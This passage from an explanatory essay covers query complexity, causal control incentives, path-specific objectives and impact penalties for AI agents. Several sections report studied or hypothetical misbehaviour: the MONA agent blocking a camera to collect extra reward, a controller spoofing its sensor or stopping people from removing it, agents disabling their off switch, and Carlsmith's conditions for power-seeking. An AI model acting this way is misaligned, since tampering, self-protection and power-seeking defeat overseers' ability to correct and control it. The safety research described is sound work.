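Rosenbaum and Suomela conjecture that there is no such problem, and prove it for the case where the algorithm does not know n and identifiers can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a deterministic algorithm visits only a few nodes of a huge graph. If we run it on a smaller graph containing only those nodes and their neighbours, it makes the same queries and gives the same output, but now visits a constant fraction of the graph. In the standard model, the algorithm could detect the change from the value of n or the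 size of the identifiers. Grunau and colleagues note that if identifiers can be exponentially large in n, the only possible deterministic volumes are Θ(1), Θ(log* n) and Θ(n).

### Objectives with one right answer

LeafColoring accepts many different solutions, and its algorithms do not know the graph in advance, whereas an objective on a known world graph has exactly one value in each state. To see how much randomness can reduce the number of readings for such an objective, we can ignore distance and let a reader look up any variable directly, counting each lookup as one reading.

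Complexity theorists compare three costs, each for the worst state:

- D is the number of readings needed without randomness, which is the adaptive count defined earlier.
- R₀ is the average number of readings for a reader who flips coins but is never wrong.
- R is the number of readings for a reader who flips coins and is right with probability at least 2/3. Repeating the procedure 249 times and taking a majority vote reduces the chance of error to less than one in a million.

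*Separations in Query Complexity Based on Pointer Functions* (2015) notes that D is at most R₀² for any yes-or-no objective defined on every combination of values. A reader who is never wrong can stop only when the values read determine the answer, so these values form a certificate. The smallest certificate in any state therefore contains at most R₀ values. D is at most the largest of these sizes among "yes" states multiplied by the largest among "no" states, so it is at most R₀².

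This product bound relies on every "yes" certificate conflicting with every "no" certificate. In LeafColoring, certificates for different outputs need not conflict, because the same tree can contain a path to a red leaf, which shows that red is an acceptable output for the root, and a path to a blue leaf, which shows that blue is also acceptable. The walk in the three-million-node tree visits at most 44 nodes on average and always gives an acceptable output. If a yes-or-no objective had R₀ = 44, then 44² = 1,936 readings would be enough without randomness.

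The NAND tree is a standard example of how randomness can reduce the amount that must be read. Suppose a game lasts exactly 20 moves, with two choices at each move, and each of the 1,048,576 final positions has a known winner. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one choice leads to a loss for the opponent. The objective is that the starting position is a win.

A deterministic reader may have to look at every final position, because an adversary can keep each earlier position undecided until the reader has seen everything below it. When the reader finishes with the first of a position's two moves, the adversary makes that move bad, so the position's value depends on the other move.

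A random reader examines the two moves in random order and skips the second if the first wins. In a winning position with only one good move, half the time the reader examines that move first. In the worst case, the reader needs about 38,000 readings on average. For n final positions, this average grows like n^0.753, while D is n.

Saks and Wigderson conjectured in 1986 that no yes-or-no function has a wider gap between D and R₀. Mukhopadhyay and Sanyal (2015), in *Towards Better Separation between Deterministic and Randomized Query Complexity*, refuted this with a function whose R₀ grows like D^0.75, ignoring powers of log D. *Separations in Query Complexity Based on Pointer Functions* gave a function whose R₀ is close to √D. The gap cannot be much wider than that, because D ≤ R₀².

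### Allowing a small chance of error

If a reader may sometimes be wrong, the best known general bound is Nisan's, D = O(R³). Ambainis, Iraids and Kokainis (2026) report in *Near-Optimal Separations of Certificate Complexity from Randomized and Quantum Query Complexity* that nobody has improved on it. The proof has three steps. Let b be the largest number of non-overlapping groups of variables that can be found in any one state such that changing any single group changes the answer.

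First, b ≤ 3R. If the reader looks at nothing in a group, changing the group cannot affect the reader's answer. A reader who is right with probability at least 2/3 both before and after the change must therefore look into the group with probability at least 1/3. With b separate groups, the reader must make at least b/3 readings on average.

Second, every state has a certificate of at most b² variables. Choose non-overlapping groups, each as small as possible, until no other group fits. Together their variables form a certificate, because if changing only other variables could change the answer, those variables would contain another group. Each group has at most b variables, because once the whole group has been changed, changing any one variable back restores the original answer. The certificate therefore has at most b² ≤ 9R² variables.

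Third, a deterministic reader can read "yes" certificates in rounds, as in the product bound. If the answer were still open after b rounds, some "no" state would fit everything read so far. The b certificates already used, and one more that is still possible, would each disagree with that state on a separate group of variables, and changing any one of these groups would make the answer "yes". That would give b + 1 such groups, but there can be at most b. The reader therefore needs at most b rounds of at most b² variables each, so D ≤ b·b² ≤ 27R³.

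The inequality b ≤ 3R shows that randomness helps little with many objectives. If the goal is for at least one leaf of a tree to be red and all are blue, changing any single leaf would change the answer, so even a randomized reader must examine at least a third of the leaves. The inequality also gives BalancedTree's lower bound without the Alice and Bob argument. A complete tree of depth 20 has 524,288 pairs of sibling leaves, any of which could contain the only fault, so answering correctly at the root two-thirds of the time takes at least 174,763 visits.

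Two papers from September 2026 show that the 9R² bound on certificates cannot be improved much. Randomized readers can therefore need far fewer readings than the shortest proof of the answer requires. Ben-David and Kothari (2026), in *Randomized query complexity can beat certificate complexity*, describe an objective about an imaginary sports event. They found this objective with substantial help from AI models.

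The event has 2n countries with n athletes each, and each pair of countries meets in one race. Outsiders can also join the races. A champion is an athlete who beats every other athlete in all of their races, has fewer than n outsiders finish ahead of them in total, and submits a form that correctly lists their results. The objective is to have a champion.

A champion must win at least n of their 2n − 1 races, since fewer than n outsiders finish ahead of them. Checking the winners of a few random races per country therefore produces a list that very likely includes any champion. The reader can then eliminate candidates by comparing two at a time. Each candidate's form records their place in a race the two shared, so checking those places exposes a false claim or shows who was slower. The reader then checks the last remaining candidate's form in full, for a total of O(n log n) readings.

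Proving that there is no champion can take far more readings. Suppose that outsiders fill every recorded place and all the forms contain only zeros. After any n²/2 readings, some athlete's form is unread and fewer than n of the places in that athlete's races have been read. The unread parts could still make that athlete the champion, so a proof takes more than n²/2 readings, or more than 500,000 when n = 1,000. The randomized reader correctly answers "no" after far fewer readings when n is large, but it cannot prove that answer.

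Ambainis and colleagues independently found a function with the same kind of gap but without the logarithmic factor. Certificates can therefore be about as large as R², so sharpening the second step of Nisan's proof cannot improve the cubic bound. The largest possible gap between D and R is unknown but lies between the square and the cube.

### Estimating an average

The polynomial bounds apply only if every combination of values is possible and the answer must be exactly right. *Separations in Query Complexity Based on Pointer Functions* gives an example in which some combinations are impossible, because either none of the n bits are 1 or at least half are. A fixed number of random readings is enough to distinguish the two cases, while a deterministic reader needs a number proportional to n.

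The same effect appears in questions about a million vases:

| Question | Readings without randomness | Readings with randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Is every vase whole? | 1,000,000 | at least 333,334, if the error may be 1/3 |
| Are more than half whole? | 1,000,000 | at least 166,667, if the error may be 1/3 |
| Are more than half whole, given that the share is at most 40% or at least 60%? | 800,001 | 231, with an error of at most 1% |
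| Is any vase broken, given that either none or at least half are? | 500,001 | 20, with an error of at most one in a million |
| What share are whole, to within one percentage point? | 980,000 | 26,492, with an error of at most 1% |

The last randomized figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If someone reads m vases at random, the share of whole vases in the sample differs from the true share by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²). The total number of vases does not appear in the formula, so 26,492 readings would also be enough for a billion vases.

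An objective that averages over many variables can have a very large support and still be estimated from a small random sample. If the objective instead requires every vase to be whole, a small sample is no longer enough. When one vase in a million is broken, a random sample of 26,492 vases includes it less than 3% of the time.

Sampling every variable equally often also fails if a few account for most of the value. If one vase accounts for half of the objective and the other 999,999 share the rest, the sample will usually miss that vase. Since the objective is known, the reader can instead pick each vase with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. The average of the readings is then an unbiased estimate of the objective, and the same formula applies.

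In the VOLUME model, the reader must also travel to each sampled variable. In the three-dimensional grid described earlier, a ball of radius 1,000,000 contains about 1.3 × 10^18 nodes. Estimating the share of its nodes that are in good order takes at most 26,492 paths of up to a million edges each, or about 26 billion visits. Visiting the whole ball would take about fifty million times as many.

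## What an objective mentions and what can affect it

The goal that a room stays at 23 °C mentions only one variable, the room's temperature. A boiler fault or a power cut can still defeat it, and so can anyone who can reach the right switch. To find out what an agent with this goal might have reason to influence, we have to follow the arrows of the causal graph back from the goal's inputs and forward from the agent's decision. This gives three sets of variables:

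- The ancestors of the support are the variables in the support and all their causal ancestors. These can affect the objective's value.
- The descendants of the decision are the variables that a directed path from the agent's decision leads to. The agent can affect these.
- The overlap contains the variables that are in both sets. The agent can affect the objective's value through these.

In a fuller model of the heated room, the weather would be an ancestor of the room's temperature but not a descendant of the decision, because a household boiler does not change the weather. A phone app that displays the temperature would be a descendant of the decision, but it would be an ancestor of the temperature only if someone acts on what it shows. An engineer who can cut the power would be an ancestor of the temperature, but would be in the overlap only if the controller can influence the engineer,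 for example by sending a fault report.

In the small world as drawn, these sets are nearly the same for every goal. Every variable except the vase can affect the sensor, room and houses goals, and all 106 variables can affect the vase goal. The controller's decision can also affect all 106, including the controller's later commands, because the boiler warms the room and the room changes the sensor's reading. The overlap therefore has 105 variables for the first three goals and 106 for the vase goal.

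Adding time to the model distinguishes the goals. Suppose influence crosses one edge per second, each variable also affects its own next value, and the objective reads its variables T seconds after a single decision by the controller. A variable is in the overlap if the number of steps from the controller to it, plus the number from it to the support, is at most T. With T = 10 and the sensor goal, the support has 14 ancestors other than the controller (counting the sensor itself), and the decision has 15 descendants. Only 9 variables are in the overlap, because influence has to get from the controller to the variable and then to the sensor within ten seconds.

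| Objective | Support | Overlap after 3 s | After 10 s | After 100 s | After 200 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor reads 23 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 54 | 104 |
| The room is at 23 °C | 1 | 2 | 10 | 55 | 104 |
| All three houses are at 18 °C or more | 3 | 5 | 10 | 55 | 104 |
| The vase is whole | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 105 |

These counts leave out the controller and treat its later commands as fixed responses to the sensor. The vase goal has the largest radius of the four, but its overlap is empty for the first 99 seconds. The sensor goal has a radius of 1, but after 200 seconds its overlap covers everything except the vase.

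### Control incentives

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, asked which variables an agent could benefit from controlling. They used causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs without loops that have special nodes for the agent's decision and for its utility, the quantity it maximises. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if the effect of its decision on X matters to its utility, apart from the decision's other effects. Formally, for every optimal policy there must be some decision d for which

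E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o].

Here o is what the agent observes, and U is its utility under the policy. X_d is the value X would have had under decision d, and U(X_d) is the utility if X takes that value while the decision's other effects stay as they are.

On a cold night, for example, the best command for the sensor goal is "on". If we keep that command but give the room the temperature it would have had with the boiler off, the sensor reads below 23 and the utility falls from 1 to 0. The controller therefore has a control incentive on the room.

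Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows a control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. The "only if" direction is simple. If there is no path from the decision to X, the decision does not affect X, and if there is no path from X to a utility node, changing X does not affect the utility. In both cases the two sides of the formula are equal.

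The other direction guarantees only that some model with the same graph has the incentive. In the small world, a path runs from the controller through the grid and back to the boiler. But if the boiler works equally well at every voltage the controller can produce, the controller has no incentive to control the voltage.

The idea of a support fits easily into Everitt and colleagues' diagrams, though they do not use it. If a diagram has one utility node, with an arrow from each variable in the support, the variables that meet their criterion are those in the overlap. The variables that have value of control, a related concept of theirs, are roughly the ancestors of the support. A variable has value of control if the agent would benefit from setting it, whether or not the agent can do so. Mild weather would help the heating controller, so the weather can have value of control, but the controller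 cannot have a control incentive on it.

*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) also distinguishes value from influence. It gives a procedure for drawing influence diagrams in which only variables that contribute value of their own get a value node, and notes that other variables may still matter through their effects.

Changing the objective can remove a control incentive. Everitt and colleagues consider a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. The posts also change the user's opinions, which affect later clicks, so the system may gain by making the user more predictable. They suggest instead rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The posts still change the user's opinions, but those changes no longer affect the utility.

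The criterion has several limits, most of which Everitt and colleagues point out. It requires a correct causal graph, and it cannot compare the strength of two incentives. Relationships that change over time, such as those of a room that someone might move, are also hard to represent in a causal diagram. The results cover one agent making one decision, although modellers can often reduce a series of decisions to one by fixing the policy for the later ones. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) presented a framework for several agents and decisions in the hope that others would extend the criteria to it.

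The definition also excludes side effects. If every optimal policy overheats a neighbour's flat but the utility does not depend on the flat, the agent has no control incentive on the flat's temperature. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses a broader definition, in which incentives depend on how the environment actually responds instead of on the causal structure of the training set-up. It includes some influence on people's preferences that would count as accidental under the older definition.

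*The Reasons that Agents Act* distinguishes control incentives from intentions. Intention concerns the reasons an agent chose its policy, while a control incentive concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose from control over a variable. Both require a path from the decision through the variable to the utility.

### Taking a path out of the objective

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. To keep an agent from exploiting delicate variables, the paper's method scores each action as if those variables had the values they would have had under a default action, so the agent gains nothing by changing them.

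The heating controller could have a path-specific objective for the neighbours' heaters. Suppose the grid is overloaded, so the controller can keep the room at 23 °C for only 40 minutes of the next hour. A surge would trip the heaters in all three houses and free enough power for the full 60 minutes. Under an ordinary objective, the surge scores 60. If the default action is to do nothing, the path-specific objective is calculated as if the heaters stay on, so the surge scores at most 40. But if the heaters trip for some other reason, the controller can still use the spare power.

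Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested a similar case in a small simulation. An agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. It earns a reward of 1 by the long path and 10 by the short path, but a person stands in the way on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10, while an agent with the path-specific objective takes the long path and earns 1. When the researchers made the second agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path, which raised its average reward to 1.43.

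The method removes a reason to change the delicate variables, but the agent may still change them as a side effect. In a second experiment, simulated users became more interested in whatever topics a recommender showed them. Three versions of the path-specific objective slowed this drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate variables are stable, meaning that actions not aimed at them rarely do harm. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt say that stability is easy to disprove with an example but hard to prove.

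Designers must also decide what is delicate, which is partly an ethical choice, and they need a causal graph. When effects last longer than one time step, experiments alone cannot determine how much of the effect travels along each path, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

*Human Control* (2023) describes an older proposal, causal indifference, as a special case. A causally indifferent agent prepares for a possible shutdown instruction but chooses its actions as if they could not affect whether the instruction comes.

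### Influence that fades with distance

A variable is either in the overlap or outside it, however weak its effect. Research on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, offers a graded measure. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, studied networks such as linked traffic signals, where each node has its own state, action and reward. They assumed that:

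- each node's next state depends only on its own action and the current states of itself and its neighbours
- each node chooses its action from its own state alone
- each node's reward depends on its own state and action and lies between 0 and some maximum, r̄
- a reward t steps in the future counts for γ^t as much as one now, where γ is between 0 and 1.

Let Q_i be the total discounted reward that node i can expect from a given starting point, meaning the initial states and actions of all nodes. If two starting points agree on every node within k edges of i, the two values of Q_i differ by at most

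r̄·γ^(k+1) / (1 − γ).

This follows because influence takes time to travel. A difference more than k edges away needs at least k + 1 steps to reach node i, so the rewards before then are the same. The formula is the largest possible total of the later rewards. It holds even if every node beyond distance k changes at once.

In the small world, the last substation is 100 steps from the sensor. The earlier objective gives a reward of 1 for each second that the sensor reads 23, with each second counting 1% less than the one before, so the maximum total is 100. If the controller's command updates every second in response to the sensor, the state of the last substation can change the expected total by at most 100 × 0.99^100, or about 37. If each second counts 10% less than the one before, the maximum total is 10, and the substation can change the expected total by at most 0.0003. The graph is the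 same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how steeply the objective discounts later seconds.

These figures are upper limits, and the real effect may be much smaller. Qu and colleagues prove a tighter bound for networks in which the influence of nodes' starting conditions fades over time. If the probabilities of each node's states and actions approach their long-run values at a rate of μ per step, γμ replaces γ as the rate of decay. With γ = 0.99, μ = 0.9 and a constant of 1 in the condition on this convergence, the limit for the last substation falls from 37 to about 0.0002.

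When the future counts as much as the present, influence may not fade with distance. Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL*, give a condition under which it still does. They assign each pair of nodes a number for how much one node's state can change the other's next state, directly or through the agents' choices. The influence along a path is at most the product of its numbers, and the total influence is at most the sum of these products over all paths. If the largest eigenvalue of the table of numbers is below 1, influence shrinks exponentially with distance. In their two-agent example the rate is 0.6, so ignoring everything more than ten steps away causes an error of order 0.6^11, or about 0.004.

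The condition depends on the policy as well as the environment. In another of their examples, one agent's next state copies the other agent's action. If the second agent hardly reacts to its own state, changing that state has little effect on the first agent. If a heating controller ignores its sensor, the room's temperature doesn't affect the boiler. The causal reach of a variable can therefore change when the agent learns a new policy, even though the support of the agent's objective stays the same.

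*The Decay of Impact with Network Distance in Linear Diffusion Processes* (2026) measured how influence weakens with distance in a simple model of its spread through networks. When influence ran both ways along every link, it generally fell exponentially with distance across the whole network. When links had a direction, this pattern held for 5 to 10 steps. Beyond that, a node's effect was usually between ten and a hundred thousand times weaker than an immediate neighbour's.

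### Near goals and tampering

Shimi's worries about near and far goals amount to an argument with three premises:

1. A near goal gives an agent a reason to tamper with its input.
2. A far goal gives an agent a reason to gather resources and influence.
3. Capable agents act on these reasons.

If all three hold, the reach of an agent's goal predicts the kind of risk it poses.

The first premise requires a way to tamper. In the small world, the controller can change the sensor's reading only by changing the room's temperature. Suppose we add a robot arm that can press a heating pad against the sensor. A controller with the sensor goal then has two ways to make the reading 23, and will use the pad if that is easier than heating the room. A controller with the room goal gains nothing from the pad, which would leave the room cold and distort the readings it uses to choose later commands. This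 supports Shimi's distinction between the two goals, but the graph alone does not show which method is easier.

Tampering also has to benefit the agent within the period it cares about. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested this in a grid where an agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera's view with one box, then push both boxes in and collect both rewards. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to do this. An agent trained to consider only its next step, using an overseer's estimate of how useful that step would be, pushed in one box as intended.

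Farquhar, Varma and colleagues used the control incentive criterion to explain the difference. An ordinary agent has a control incentive on all future states and rewards, while their short-sighted agent has one only on the current state, the current reward and the overseer's approval. The short-sighted agent can still have a reason to mislead the overseer or to tamper in a single step. In another experiment, the overseer's approval depended on what happened after the action, and multi-step cheating returned.

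A near goal can also give an agent reasons to influence distant things if the agent wants to be very sure of achieving it. Suppose four independent faults could stop the sensor from reading 23 throughout the next year:

| Fault | Probability | Chance of success after preventing this fault and those above it |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor breaks | 2% | 98.4% |
| The boiler breaks | 1% | 99.4% |
| The grid fails | 0.5% | 99.9% |
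| Someone removes the controller | 0.1% | 100% |

Without precautions, the chance of success is 96.4%, so a controller that needs only 95% can leave everything alone. If it needs more than 99.5%, it must protect itself against a grid failure, and if it needs more than 99.9%, it must also stop people from removing it. If it tampers with its input by using a battery-powered device to send a false reading of 23, the boiler and the grid no longer matter, but someone could still find the device and take it away. An agent can therefore have reasons both to tamper with its input and to gain power over its surroundings.

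Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a more extreme example, a superintelligent robot whose reward is a random function of its camera images. This objective is defined only on the robot's input, so its radius is 1. An untrained robot would just fall over, but they argue that a superintelligent one would do everything in its power to get highly rewarded images, which would probably mean rearranging the world in a catastrophic way.

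Their theorem covers fixed objectives that reward outcomes, including outcomes that are sequences of observations. Under the conditions they set out, pursuing almost any such objective leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. The designer could avoid this by supplying an impractically large amount of information about what people want, or by limiting the agent's capability by the right amount, which still produces valuable results. In this model, the danger depends on the agent's capability and on how much the objective reflects human preferences, even when the objective has a small radius.

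### Far goals and resources

The second premise fails when a far goal needs little or no action, as the vase goal often does. It also fails when the agent can't affect the goal, for example because someone has cut the power line to the vase's town.

Discounting can have nearly the same effect. The controller's actions cannot affect the vase in less than 100 seconds. If the controller receives a reward of 1 for each second that the vase is whole, and each second counts 10% less than the one before, the total rewards from its best and worst plans differ by at most 0.0003 out of a possible 10, so even a small penalty for acting would outweigh the difference.

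Far goals also differ in how much of a resource they can use. Suppose a town has 1,000 houses, and each house takes one unit of power to heat. One goal is to have at least three warm houses, and another is to have as many warm houses as possible. Both goals depend on all 1,000 houses, so they have the same support and radius. If heating always works, the first goal needs three units, while the second can use 1,000.

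If each heater has an independent 10% chance of failing, the first goal also benefits from extra power. Heating three houses succeeds 73% of the time, heating five succeeds 99.1% of the time, and heating ten fails less than once in two million attempts. Each extra house helps less than the one before. The controller will eventually stop adding houses if power has a cost or if it accepts a small risk of failure, but not if it only maximises its chance of success.

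Some writers on AI safety want developers to avoid scope-sensitive goals, which are always better satisfied by more of something. Under one proposal, an AI system is restrained if it pursues no such goals, either as ends or as means. Proponents argue that systems with scope-sensitive goals have more reason to take over, and that any single set of values that came to control the future would probably leave out much of what most people care about. This could happen even if the AI faithfully served whoever built it. Restrained systems would have less reason to seek a decisive advantage, which would leave room for many groups and for values to keep changing.

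Maximising profit is scope-sensitive under this proposal, while finding a cure for cancer and preventing wars are not, although all three can depend on events around the world. The proposal therefore concerns how much can be used in pursuing a goal, not how widely the events it depends on are spread. Its acknowledged drawbacks are that restraint would probably slow technological progress and that restrained systems would have to be able to stop an unrestrained one. A reader raised the further difficulty that one restrained system could write a detailed plan for maximising profit and another could carry it out. Together they would pursue an unlimited goal, even though each had only a limited task.

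The AI researcher Richard Ngo lists scale as one of six traits of goal-directed agents, along with self-awareness, planning, a concern with consequences, internal unity and flexibility. An agent's scale is how sensitive its choices are to effects over large distances and long periods, and like the other traits, it is a matter of degree. In his account, the usual argument that agents will seek power applies only to those whose goals are large enough to benefit from power and who would pursue it even to extremes.

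Developers train AI systems in small settings, so a large-scale goal would have to generalise from smaller-scale ones. Ngo considers this likely because humans evolved in small groups, yet some now try to influence the whole world for centuries to come. Companies will also want systems that can do long-term work, such as running a business.

Ngo also describes cases where the scale of an AI's goals poorly predicts whether it will seek power. An AI with a large-scale goal of remaining subordinate to humans might never seek influence, while another might want power for its own sake. Humanity came to dominate the planet through many people's small gains, such as slightly better tools, without anyone planning centuries ahead. A large number of AI systems with modest goals could conceivably do something similar.

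### When power-seeking is worthwhile

The third premise concerns whether a system with a reason to seek power will act on it. In an essay on when AI systems would seek power against their developers' wishes, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out three groups of conditions. First, the system must make plans, consider plans that involve gaining power, and follow its chosen plan consistently. Second, it must care about consequences over a period long enough to gain and use power. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from stolen computing power but not have time to steal it. Third, seeking power must be the best choice overall.

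For the third condition, Carlsmith compares the system's best plan for gaining power with its best alternative. The comparison depends on the chance of success and on four other quantities: how much the system values the power it would gain (A), how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it (I), how bad it considers a failed attempt (F), and how satisfied it would be with the alternative (S). Carlsmith does not give a formula, but a simple version is that the system seeks power if

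p·(A − I) − (1 − p)·F > S,

where p is the probability of success. With A = 10, I = 2, F = 6 and S = 3, the left side is 1 when p is 0.5, so the system chooses the alternative. When p is 0.95, the left side is 7.3, and the system seeks power. The choice changes at a probability of about 64%, although the objective and its reach stay the same.

Developers can therefore reduce the risk by changing a system's options as well as its motivations, for example by making attempts less likely to succeed or the alternative more attractive. Carlsmith thinks many useful tasks are too short to encourage large-scale power-seeking. But a system could acquire a longer horizon by accident, such as by learning a version of "harmlessness" that includes preventing harm in the distant future.

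These safeguards weaken if a system can take over the world easily and in many ways. Failure is then so unlikely that F hardly matters, and the system can probably find a method it does not mind using, which makes I small. Carlsmith argues that the system then needs to value having taken over only slightly more than its best alternative. A near goal could be enough if the system is determined to protect its sensor from every possible fault.

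## Impact penalties: measuring what an agent changes

An agent with a near goal can still change distant things, so some AI safety researchers penalise the changes themselves. An impact penalty lowers an agent's reward according to how far the world has moved from a baseline state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward at each step as

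r(s_t, a_t) − β·d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}).

Here r is the reward for the task, s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and β is the weight of the penalty.

A suitable penalty weight allows the changes a task requires and discourages unnecessary ones. Suppose breaking a vase and breaking some eggs each incur a penalty of 10. A robot won't walk through the vase to save time worth 1, but it will break the eggs to make an omelette worth 50. A strict rule against irreversible changes would prevent the omelette, however much it was worth.

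Recent work still uses this form. For example, *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the outcome of an action and subtracts β times its rate of harm compared with a reference action.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the state of the world when the agent is switched on. It works well if only the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues use a sushi restaurant in a gridworld, a small simulated world made of squares, to show what can go wrong otherwise. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer, who eats it at the end of the belt. The agent only has to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. But once the customer has eaten the sushi, the world cannot return to its starting state. To avoid the penalty for this, the agent takes the dish off the belt, which is an example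 of what is called interference.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. If a conveyor belt is carrying sushi to a customer, the customer would have eaten it anyway, so this baseline gives the agent no reason to interfere. The baseline causes a problem when the belt carries a vase that will break at the end and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so after the rescue the agent continues to be penalized because the vase is whole. It can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to reduce the penalty, which is called offsetting.

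The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. With this baseline, the penalty for moving the vase applies only once, in the step when the agent earns the reward. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase where it is, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

In its simplest form, this baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it lands, the baseline already includes the break. Researchers therefore add inaction rollouts, predictions of what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. The vase breaks in the rollout that starts after the drop but not in the one that starts from the baseline, so the agent is penalized for the damage when it drops the vase.

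### Measures of deviation

Several measures of deviation depend on how easily the agent can get from one state to another. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max_π E[γ_r^N],

where N is the number of steps needed to get from x to y under policy π, and γ_r is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ_r = 1, this is the highest probability with which the agent can ever reach y.

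Unreachability measures how hard it is to return to the baseline:

d_UR(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′).

With γ_r = 0.99, a change that takes one step to undo scores 0.01, one that takes 69 steps scores about 0.5, and one that the agent can never undo scores 1. Unreachability therefore depends on how long a change takes to undo, whereas mending volume counts the labels a repair must change. Unreachability also gives every permanent change the same score, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred.

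Relative reachability is meant to fix this. It averages the loss of reachability over the set S of all states:

d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

Attainable utility, a measure by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, replaces the states with a set G of auxiliary goals:

d_AU(s; s′) = (1/|G|) Σ_g |V_g(s′) − V_g(s)|,

where V_g(s) is the most reward the agent could earn for goal g if it started from s. The auxiliary goals are not tasks for the agent. They only test whether an action has changed what the agent could achieve.

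Krakovna and colleagues treat both as value-difference measures, which have the form

d(s; s′) = Σ_x w_x·f(V_x(s′) − V_x(s)).

Each x is a source of value, w_x is its weight, and f determines how differences in value count. In relative reachability, each x is a state, its value is its reachability, and f is zero for gains. In attainable utility, each x is an auxiliary goal and f is the absolute value, so both gains and losses add to the penalty. A designer can combine either set of values with either f.

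### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of the three baselines and three measures, with several variants of each. Besides the sushi and vase worlds, they used a world in which a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes the box sideways and can still move it afterwards. But moving it back leaves the agent on the other side of the box, so the agent can't return to the exact starting state after taking either path.

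The agents used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each state by trial and error. They trained for 10,000 episodes, with random exploration falling to zero over the first 9,000. For each penalty and world, the researchers tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that performed best over the last 100 episodes. They averaged the final results over 20 runs.

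| Baseline | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the vase off the belt | Keeps the box out of the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | only with unreachability | yes | yes, except with unreachability |
| Inaction | yes | only with undiscounted measures that ignore gains; discounted attainable utility that ignores gains gave mixed results | yes, except with unreachability |
| Stepwise inaction | yes | yes | yes, except with unreachability |

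Unreachability passed the sushi test with the starting-state baseline only because the starting state was out of reach whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always 1 and had no effect on the agent's choices. Undiscounted measures that ignore gains avoided offsetting because the agent could put the vase back at any time, so taking it off the belt carried no penalty and there was nothing to offset.

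In a fourth world, the agent could disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility prevented this only when they penalised gains as well as losses. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also hinder desirable changes.

These experiments show which bad incentives each design creates, but they made the designer's job easier than it would be in practice. The researchers used a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing. They also chose β using a score, hidden from the agent, for the behaviour they wanted. A designer who could compute that score in practice could use it as the reward and would not need a penalty. For language-model agents, researchers have mostly studied side effects by testing systems rather than by training with penalties, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026).

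### Breaking some of the vases

The measures grow differently with the amount of damage, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a room contains k vases that an agent can break but not mend, and nothing else in the room can change. All the vases are whole in the baseline, and the agent breaks j of them.

Unreachability is 1 for any j above zero, because the agent cannot return to the baseline.

There are 2^k possible states, one for each set of broken vases. All of them are reachable from the baseline. After the agent breaks j vases, it can reach only the 2^(k−j) states in which those vases are broken. Undiscounted relative reachability is therefore

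(2^k − 2^(k−j)) / 2^k = 1 − 2^(−j).

An example with two vases in Krakovna and colleagues' paper agrees with this formula. Breaking one of the two scores 1/2.

For attainable utility, suppose there is one auxiliary goal for each of the k vases, worth 1 if that vase stays whole and 0 otherwise. Breaking j vases reduces j of the k values from 1 to 0, so the measure is j/k.

The last column below shows the size of the affected set, meaning the number of variables whose values differ from the baseline. The table includes this count only for comparison, as it is not one of the published penalties.

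| Vases broken, out of 10 | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.969 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 | 10 |

Under relative reachability, the penalty for breaking two vases is clearly larger than for breaking one, but the penalty for breaking ten is barely larger than for breaking five. Suppose β is 10 and an agent that has already broken five vases can gain 1 by breaking the other five. The extra penalty is about 0.3 under relative reachability, so the agent breaks them, but 5 under attainable utility, so it leaves them intact.

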